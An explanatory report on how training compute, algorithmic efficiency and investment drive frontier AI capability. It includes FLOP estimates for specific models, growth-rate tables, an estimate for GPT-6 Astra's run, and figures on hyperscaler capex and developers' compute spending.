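# Compute, algorithmic progress and investment as drivers of frontier AI capability

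## What are the three drivers, and how do they combine?

The capability of the most advanced AI models depends on three inputs that have all grown fast over the past decade: investment, compute and algorithmic progress. Investment is the money developers put into building models. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train them. Algorithmic progress is the improvement in methods and data that lets a developer reach the same result with less calculation. The three overlap, since investment pays for both the compute and the people who improve the algorithms. Some disagreements about what drives AI are about which input a given gain should be attributed to, so the definitions need some care.

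### Training runs and FLOP

A current AI model is a neural network, essentially a very long list of numbers called weights, which determine how the network turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A training run is the process of finding good weights. A computer passes examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training shapes the model for use, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Frontier models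 are the largest or most capable models at any given time.

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP a run uses. (Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed.) OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", shows two ways to estimate this total, with AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, as one of its examples. The first is to count the operations. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million images, went through them 90 times, and needed about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process one image. Each step is two operations, and learning from an image takes about three times as much work as processing it, so the total is roughly 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The second is to multiply the hardware's speed by its running time. Two graphics chips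 running for five to six days at an assumed third of their known peak speed would perform about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI found that the two methods often agree about this closely when both can be used, though it aimed only for estimates within a factor of two or three. Developers now publish much less about their runs than they did then.

Most of the growth rates below come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. The largest training run in its summary of its data is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a billion times the compute used to train AlexNet. Such estimates usually leave out the experiments that led up to the final training run.

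### Scaling laws

Compute matters so much because of an empirical regularity called a scaling law. Suppose a developer trains a series of models of the same general design, each with more compute than the last, with model size and data growing to match. The loss, a number for how badly a model predicts text or images, then falls along a smooth curve:

L = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, L₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. Because C is raised to a power, multiplying it by ten always shrinks the removable part of the error by the same proportion. If b were 0.05, for illustration, each tenfold increase would cut that part by about 11%. The percentage cut is the same from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP as from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, although the second step takes a thousand times as much additional compute.

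This is why people in the field count compute in multiples, or in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and why steady improvement takes so much money. But the law covers prediction error, and nobody has an equally clean formula for how lower error turns into useful skills. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen along a roughly straight line while compute has multiplied, as one would expect if equal multiples of compute produced equal gains. But the slope has changed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts it at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, against 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. So a given multiple of compute produces a similar gain only as long as training methods stay much the same.

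### Effective compute

A better recipe gets a developer further on the same compute. Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had in 2020 and does far better on MMLU, a widely used benchmark. To put such gains on the same scale as hardware, researchers ask how much more compute the old method would have needed to match the new one. If the answer is five times, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of five, and a run that uses it has five times as much effective compute as its raw FLOP count. Written out in full:

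effective compute = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The first two terms multiply to give physical training compute. The third measures how much efficiency has improved since a reference date, when its value was one.

"Dollars spent on the run" normally means an amortised cost, which counts only the share of the chips' price that matches the share of their working life the run uses. A longer run costs more on this definition, so the spending term already includes training time. Some analysts instead count the full purchase price of the chips and data centres, and so need a separate term for training time. "Algorithmic efficiency" includes better training data as well as better algorithms, and the data may well account for most of it. The formula also assumes that an innovation gives the same gain at every scale. If a method helps large runs more than small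 ones, efficiency depends on compute and the terms can't be cleanly separated.

In the formula, compute is what a budget buys at a given price rather than a separate driver, and larger budgets account for most of its growth. Epoch AI estimates that, in 2023 dollars, GPT-3 cost about $2 million to train in 2020 and used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, while Grok 4 cost about $500 million and used 5 × 10²⁶. Spending therefore rose about 250-fold and compute about 1,600-fold, so FLOP per dollar rose six- or sevenfold. Listing investment and compute as separate contributions to that growth counts most of it twice.

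Investment also pays for algorithmic progress. For key models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI estimated that research and development staff made up 29–49% of the cost of development and hardware 47–67%, counting the compute for experiments as well as the final run. Better algorithms come from those staff and experiments, so an accounting that credits 40% of growth to algorithms doesn't show that this growth would have happened without the investment.

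### Where the accounting came from

OpenAI's 2018 analysis already named three factors, but they were algorithmic innovation, data and compute. It measured only compute because it considered the other two hard to track, and found that the compute used in prominent training runs had grown about tenfold a year since 2012. Using about ten times as much data, Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* later found a doubling time of about six months, compared with OpenAI's 3.4. OpenAI used price and spending to explain the growth it found, attributing some of it to chips that did more operations per dollar and most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

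*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracked how much compute it took to match AlexNet's performance on its original image-recognition task. The compute required fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. OpenAI's summary of the work compared this with the elevenfold fall in cost that Moore's law, the long-run trend towards cheaper computing, would have given over the same period.

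The split into spending, hardware prices and algorithms comes from Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how many FLOP it would take to train an AI system with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, using the algorithms of 2020. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much compute by projecting three trends, according to Epoch AI's guide to the report. Algorithmic progress lowers the number of FLOP required, while falling compute prices and rising willingness to spend increase the number a developer can buy.

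The combined result can depend heavily on one term, as later data showed for Cotra's forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares Cotra's inputs with later figures from Epoch AI. Cotra's estimates for spending and prices were close, but she estimated that efficiency would grow about 30% a year, while the later figure was 200%, a tripling each year. Cotra had acknowledged that the efficiency estimate had the least research behind it.

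### A worked example

Under the formula, growth rates multiply. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of frontier training runs is rising 3.5× a year and the computing performance per dollar of AI chips is rising 1.49× a year, so physical training compute should grow 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2× a year. The dashboard's direct estimate for frontier language models is 5× a year since 2020.

The dashboard gives no rate for efficiency. The Astral Codex Ten comparison uses 3× a year. The *Gradient Updates* essay calls that overly conservative and offers a best guess of 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. Effective compute grows about 16× a year if efficiency grows 3×, and about 52× if it grows 10×.

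Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each factor's share is the logarithm of its growth rate divided by the sum of all three logarithms. Epoch AI has used the same method to split the growth of physical compute among more chips, longer runs and faster chips. The method suits this subject because, under a scaling law, a doubling from any source has the same effect. If efficiency grows 3×, spending's share is ln 3.5 / (ln 3.5 + ln 1.49 + ln 3) = 1.25 / 2.75, or about 46%.

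| Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Share from spending | Share from hardware price-performance | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of the 80% range) | 10× | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| 3× | 16× | 46% | 14% | 40% |
| 10× (best guess) | 52× | 32% | 10% | 58% |
| 50× (high end of the 80% range) | 261× | 23% | 7% | 70% |

Spending has the largest share in the first two rows and algorithms in the last two, although the rows differ only in the efficiency rate, which is the number researchers know least well. Any confident claim that spending or algorithms account for most of the growth in effective compute therefore depends in practice on the efficiency rate assumed. The hardware share is smaller than the spending share in every row because the hardware rate is 1.49 and the spending rate is 3.5.

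The other two inputs are firmer, but they do not cover the same years. The price-performance figure runs from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, in constant dollars, and Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 1.36× to 1.66×. Price-performance grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then nearly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The figure is also based on the chips' rated peak speed, which real training runs do not reach. The dashboard gives no starting year for the 3.5× growth in cost. It is reassuring that the product is so close to the measured 5×, but this is partly luck.

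The result depends heavily on which cost estimate is used. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the amortised cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0× to 2.9×. Multiplying that by 1.49 gives growth in physical compute of only 3.6× a year, well below the trend since 2020. The two cost estimates could both be right, since they cover different periods and different sets of models, but growth rates from different studies cannot always be combined in one formula.

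### Transformative AI and the number of attempts

Cotra's target was transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Cotra defined it more exactly as AI able to speed up economic growth tenfold, roughly the increase from about 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution to about 1% after it. Nobody knows how much effective compute that would take, or whether any amount would be enough. But some training runs are plainly too small to have a chance. We can call a run an attempt if it is large enough, given the algorithms of its day, to have a real chance of producing transformative AI.

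All three terms of the formula affect both the size of the largest training run and the number of runs. If price-performance grows 1.49× a year and efficiency 3×, the cost of reaching a given level of effective compute falls by a factor of about 4.5 each year. A level that costs $1 billion today would cost about $220 million after one year and $50 million after two. If efficiency grew 10× a year, it would cost $67 million and then under $5 million. As the cost falls, more developers can afford to reach that level, provided they have access to the better methods, and those who could already afford one run can afford several. If a developer's spending also follows the 3.5× trend, after a year it could train one model with 16 times the effective compute, 16 models at the old level, or some mixture.

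The arithmetic is most reliable for capability levels that models have already reached, because researchers can measure how the cost of reaching them falls. No such record exists for a transformative model. Cotra pointed out that researchers cannot work directly on making such a model cheaper before one exists. They improve image classifiers and language models instead, and the savings may carry over only in part. If so, the cost of attempting to train a transformative model would fall more slowly than the measured rates suggest.

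## How fast has the compute in frontier training runs grown?

Physical training compute has a longer and better record than the other inputs to AI progress. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 5× a year for frontier language models since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. That rate is the slope of a line fitted to estimates for individual models. Some of those estimates follow almost directly from what the developer published, while others could be wrong by a factor of three or more.

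### Estimating the compute of a single run

When a developer publishes the size of a model and the amount of data it trained on, the estimate takes one line:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words that developers split text into. The 6 follows the same reasoning as the AlexNet count above. Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, and learning from it triples the total to six.

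Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same figure and rates it as high-precision. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the active ones. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, activates about 37 billion parameters per token and was pre-trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using its total parameter count would overstate the compute many times over.

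OpenAI published neither number for GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead comes from the hardware and the length of the run:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed per chip × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) assumed 30–50% when converting compute into cost. Sometimes only a rough budget is known. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI inferred from this that the training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range.

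When benchmark scores are the only evidence of a model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates the compute from them. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the score of the model in question. The median across benchmarks is the estimate. Epoch AI tested the method on held-out models with known compute, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average (90% interval 1.1 to 5.0). The method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the Llama model above, which is fairly close, but 4.6 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V2, whose true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

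These estimates also tend to be too high for newer models. As algorithms improve, a model needs less compute to reach a given score, so a curve fitted to older models overstates what the developer used. Epoch AI tried to limit the problem by leaving out reference models less efficient than the Llama 3 family. Partly for this reason, it made no benchmark-based estimate for Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also made none for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, whose scores depend partly on how long they work on each question. These estimates can't be used to measure how much compute contributes to performance, because the method already assumes a relationship between the two.

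### The fivefold trend and its predecessors

Epoch AI has found that training compute grew 4× to 5× a year each time it has studied the period since 2010, but the rate depends on which models it counts. Its 2022 study, *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, found growth of about 4× a year among notable models between 2010 and 2022, which is the six-month doubling time mentioned earlier. A model counts as notable if it is highly cited, sets a record on a recognised benchmark, is historically important or has many users. Growth was slower before 2010 and among the very largest models from 2016. Epoch AI's 2024 update used three times as many compute estimates and separated the groups more carefully.

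| Models covered | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7× to 4.6× |
| Models among the ten largest so far at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9× to 5.7× |
| The same, without two AlphaGo models | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6× to 4.9× |
| The same, with the AlphaGo models | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× | 2.8× to 4.1× |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4× to 12.2× |
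| Language models among the ten largest so far | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1× to 7.3× |
| Frontier language models, current series | since 2020 | 5× | 4× to 6× |

The highest rate in the table, 9.5×, mostly reflects language models catching up. They started with far less training compute than the largest AI systems of 2017, which played games, and reached the same level around the time of GPT-3 in 2020. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the frontier itself.

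The AlphaGo rows show how much two models can change the estimated growth rate. DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go, used over ten times as much compute as any model before them, most of it to simulate games that produced training data. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. OpenAI's 2018 analysis ended with AlphaGo Zero, which helps explain why its rate of about tenfold a year was so much higher than any rate Epoch AI has since found for the frontier.

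Even without those two models, Epoch AI found strong evidence that growth in frontier training compute slowed at some point in the 2010s, though the date is uncertain. It suggests that early researchers used much less compute than they could have. Once they saw that larger networks worked better, they could scale up quickly on existing hardware. Training runs above roughly 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation.

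Because growth compounds, an interval of 4× to 6× a year leads to very different totals. After six years, 4× a year multiplies compute by about 4,100 and 6× a year by about 46,700. The central estimate is at least consistent across developers. The 2024 update found growth of about 5× a year for the largest models of both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 7× for Meta's, with wide intervals.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

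A developer can put more compute into a run by using more chips, using faster ones or running them for longer. Epoch AI measured all three for the ten largest models at any time since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69× a year, the length of runs 1.53× and the speed of each chip 1.41×. By the logarithmic method described above, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. For the five largest models alone, the share from more chips was closer to half.

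The three rates multiply to about 3.6× a year, less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly for the same group. They differ because many models lack one or more of the three figures, so each rate comes from a slightly different set of models. For the models with all three figures, their product grew 4.3× a year. Utilisation may also have risen, by about 1.1× a year, but only 22 models had an estimate.

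A chip can be faster without having better price-performance. If a new chip is twice as fast but costs twice as much, a developer can train a larger model on the same number of chips, but each dollar still buys the same amount of compute. The number of chips a developer can use at once also depends partly on engineering. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute to train that model, so OpenAI had to spread the run over several.

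### Why runs longer than about nine months do not pay

Run length is the only part of this growth with a known economic limit. In a narrower sample of 38 frontier language models released since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.4× a year (90% interval 1.3× to 1.5×). A longer run gets more compute from the same chips, but it ties the developer to the chips and methods chosen at the start. If chips and algorithms are improving quickly, a competitor who starts later can overtake that developer.

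A simple version of the argument takes a developer who wants the best possible model on a fixed date. Let g be the combined rate at which hardware and algorithms improve, in logarithmic terms. A run of length t must start t years before the date, when a dollar bought only e^(−gt) as much effective compute per day of training. The run's total effective compute is therefore proportional to

t × e^(−gt)

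This rises with t at first, because the run has more days. It peaks at t = 1/g and then falls, because the disadvantage of starting with older technology outweighs the extra days. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware price-performance 1.35×. This gives g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, so 1/g is 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's central estimate. On the 1.4× trend, runs would reach that length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

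The limit on run length depends mostly on algorithmic progress, the least certain input. If algorithms improve 10× a year, *Gradient Updates*' best guess, the same formula gives a limit of 4.6 months, which many runs may have reached already. Growing budgets would also shorten the limit, because developers who waited to start would have more money to spend. Epoch AI left budget growth out because it thinks developers can add newly bought chips during a run. By the same logic, developers who could adopt better algorithms during a run would have less reason to stop early.

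If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth of 5× a year would fall to about 3.6×. Over three years, compute would grow 46-fold instead of 125-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, but this would cost more.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and reinforcement learning

Until GPT-5 in 2025, each full generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about 100 times the training compute of the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training compute to continue this trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, a larger model released earlier that year.

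The explanation is post-training. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then researchers found ways to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, which made extra post-training compute much more valuable. Epoch AI roughly estimates that developers could use these methods to match a model's performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by cutting pre-training to $20 million and keeping post-training at $2 million.

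Applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 might have produced an even better model. Epoch AI's explanation for why OpenAI didn't do so is that reinforcement learning on a large model needs more experiments, more time and more specially designed training tasks, and OpenAI was under pressure because Anthropic's models were better at coding. So OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. Its total research compute probably still went up. Epoch AI estimates that spending on it rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Estimates of compute in the final training run don't include that increase, and Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

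The comparison is inexact because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute was used to train GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times the figure for GPT-4. But tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* puts GPT-4.5's pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 also suggests a higher figure, since Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 probably cost only slightly less than Grok 4.

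In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the largest training runs did not always produce the best models. Most of the best-performing models from that period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The trend of 5× growth a year, which describes the largest runs, would have multiplied compute by more than 50.

Epoch AI expected the detour to be short. It cites one estimate that developers could scale up reinforcement-learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and each further increase would then substantially raise the total compute of the run.

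The compute used in reinforcement learning is also much harder to measure. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens assumes that the model learns from a fixed set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates its own attempts at a task, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and then learns from some or all of them. An outsider would need to know how many attempts the developer generated, how long they were and how many it discarded. Chips also tend to run further below their peak speed while a model is generating text. Epoch AI adds that when a large model writes training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's training should count towards the smaller one's total. In 2024 Epoch AI could set AlphaGo aside as unusual because most of its compute went into generating data, but a growing share of the compute for language models now goes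 into generating data too.

### Does the trend still hold?

Grok 4 is still the largest run in Epoch AI's published summary, but OpenAI has probably passed it. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came from its largest training run, which used more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics chips) in Texas. This bears out Epoch AI's forecast that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI gave no FLOP figure, but the hardware details allow a rough estimate.

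The chips were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell type, as PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reported, which have a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a training time of 90 to 120 days, without a source. Taking 105 days, or 9.1 million seconds, and 40% utilisation:

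100,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × (9.1 × 10⁶) × 0.4 ≈ 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Assuming utilisation of 30–50% and the full range of training times gives between 6 × 10²⁶ and 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The next table compares this with earlier runs that were the largest known, or close to it, when their models came out. The last two columns show what training compute would have been if it had grown at a constant rate from GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. This extends a check Epoch AI made in 2024 for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

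| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | At 4× a year | At 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 7.5 × 10²⁷ |

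Every run up to Grok 4 falls between the two lines. Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and it came only weeks later than Rahman and colleagues had projected in 2024, assuming growth of 4× a year. In the year and a half since Grok-3, the compute used in the largest known run has roughly doubled, whereas growth of 5× a year would have multiplied it by twelve.

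The estimate for Astra could easily be too low. *GPT 6*, an unofficial tracking page, dates Astra's pre-training from about January to July 2026. That is much longer than Infobae's 90 to 120 days and closer to the six or seven months that the trend in run length would imply. Lower-precision (8-bit) arithmetic could also double the chips' speed. Six months at 50% utilisation and 8-bit speed would give almost 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, well above the 4× line but only half of the 5× line. A developer that publishes nothing about its hardware may also have trained something larger.

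Compute in the largest known run has therefore probably grown more slowly than 5× a year since early 2025. If Astra was at the upper end of these estimates, growth since 2020 still averages between 4× and 5× a year. A slope fitted to six years of data changes little after one slow year, especially when few of the newest models have an estimate. Epoch AI's 5× summarizes 2020 to early 2025 well but is a weaker guide to 2026.

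A lack of hardware does not seem to explain the slowdown. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that in December 2025 the largest site could do the work of more than 20 GPT-4 runs a month, or over 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is nearly enough to train Grok 4. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The capacity for much larger runs therefore exists, even if developers also need it for experiments and serving users.

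Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects OpenAI's next model to use 400,000 GPUs. If the run used the same type of chip and lasted as long as Astra's, the estimate above would rise to about 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would put the largest known run back on the 4× line if OpenAI released the model by about the end of February 2027.

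## How much is being spent, by whom, and can it be financed?

"AI spending" can mean three very different amounts. The largest is the industry's capital expenditure, or capex, which is its spending on long-lived assets such as chips, data centres and power equipment. Four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion on capex in 2026. The second is a developer's compute bill, which is what a company such as OpenAI pays each year to use chips, most of which other companies own. OpenAI plans to pay about $50 billion in 2026. The third is the cost of a training run, which is the part of the compute bill spent on making a single model. It was about $500 million for Grok 4, and would be billions of dollars for an OpenAI run on 400,000 GPUs.

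### How capex becomes rented compute

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent it, mainly from hyperscalers, the companies that build the largest data centres. A hyperscaler pays for buildings, power equipment and servers upfront and earns the money back over several years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Google as saying that servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026. Google expects this equipment to last six years. The rest went on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years.

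One of Anthropic's leases gives an idea of the exchange rate between capex and compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a company that is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. (The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they need.) Google's existing TPUs provide about 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A gigawatt is therefore about a million H100-equivalents, and over five years:

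(1,000,000 × 8,760 hours × 5) ÷ $34.5 billion ≈ 1.3 hours per dollar

A dollar of capex on these chips buys about 1.3 hours of computing on one H100-equivalent, or roughly 80 cents an hour. Anthropic will pay more than that because it also has to cover interest, electricity and the building. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour in 2024.

Most of one year's capex turns into compute bills in later years, so adding the two counts the same chips twice. Capex is also only a rough guide to how much AI compute the industry is adding. Only $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion capex in the third quarter went to its cloud business. Some of the growth in capex reflects higher prices. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned 2026 capex to price increases for memory chips and other components. Capex also leaves out some data centre spending. Meta is putting up only 20% of the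 expected $41 billion cost of two data centre projects and will lease them from 2028 and 2029, according to Fitzgerald.

### Capex from 2024 to 2027

The spending totals that news reports quote most often cover Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* gives the 2025 figure and the plans for 2026 as they stood after first-quarter results. The other figures in this table come from Fitzgerald.

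| Year | Capex of the four companies | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $250 billion | Actual spending |
| 2025 | $410 billion | Actual spending |
| 2026 | $725 billion | Plans after first-quarter results |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion | Plans after third-quarter results |
| 2027 | about $1 trillion | Fitzgerald's expectation |

Total planned spending for 2026 has barely changed since the spring, but the split between companies has shifted. Microsoft cut its plan from $190 billion to $170 billion, while Google raised its plan to $195–205 billion. Amazon now expects to spend $220 billion, up from $200 billion in January, and Meta expects to spend $135–145 billion. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and over $515 billion in the first nine months. They can therefore meet their plans by spending about as much in the fourth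 quarter as they did in the third.

The total is higher when it includes Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI and others. Oracle and the other four companies spent $230 billion in their most recent quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Epoch AI's measure, which covers AI capital spending by all companies, is already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

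Bank of America forecasts that hyperscalers could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. That would be 59% more than the four companies' 2026 capex of $730 billion, though the forecast may cover more companies. Capex of $1 trillion would be a 37% increase. Either would be slower growth than in 2026, when the four companies' capex is on course to rise by almost 80%.

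### What developers pay

The leading developers' compute spending has grown much faster than capex. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. He estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing 3× a year.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
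|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $0.4 billion | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion | nearly $19 billion in nine months |
| OpenAI | – | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | about $50 billion planned |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from press reports that Epoch AI uses in its estimates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the figure for its 2026 plan in testimony. Anthropic's 2026 figures are firmer because it published them in its S-1, the document a US company must file before selling shares to the public.

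Anthropic's bill recently grew faster than the amount of compute it used, because it paid higher prices for some of that compute. Its third-quarter bill included $5.0 billion for compute rented on short-term contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic said this compute cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts.

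### Research, training runs and users

AI companies use compute for research and development (R&D) and for serving users, and the split varies a good deal between companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. The next table shows the split in dollars where company accounts or press reports give one. The 2025 figures come from Epoch AI, and the 2026 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

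| Company | Period | R&D compute | Compute for serving users | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic | first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at least 66% |
| MiniMax (China) | first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai (China) | first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

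Anthropic's R&D figure for 2026 includes its own staff's use of Claude, and its serving figure includes free users. The two Anthropic rows aren't exactly comparable because the first relies on press reports from before the S-1. A high R&D share doesn't necessarily mean low demand. Anthropic said that customers consistently wanted more compute than it had, so it could have served more of them by doing less research.

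None of these figures separates final training runs from the rest of R&D, but the GPT-6 Astra run allows a rough estimate of what one costs. Epoch AI rates a Grace Blackwell GPU at about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so 100,000 of them running for 105 days would provide about 640 million H100-equivalent hours. At $1.50 to $2.50 an hour, Epoch AI's range for what Anthropic paid in 2024, the run would have cost $1.0–1.6 billion, or 2–3% of OpenAI's planned compute bill for 2026. If it lasted six months, it could have cost as much as $2.8 billion, still less than 6% of that bill. Changes in rental prices since 2024 make these estimates less certain.

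Similarly, a few tens of millions of dollars for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be about 1% of Anthropic's R&D compute in 2025. These shares fit Epoch AI's finding that experiments used most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. A developer could therefore spend several times as much on its largest run without a larger budget, if it gave up some experiments or served fewer users.

### How much of the world's compute developers use

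Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the AI compute in operation worldwide at the end of 2025.

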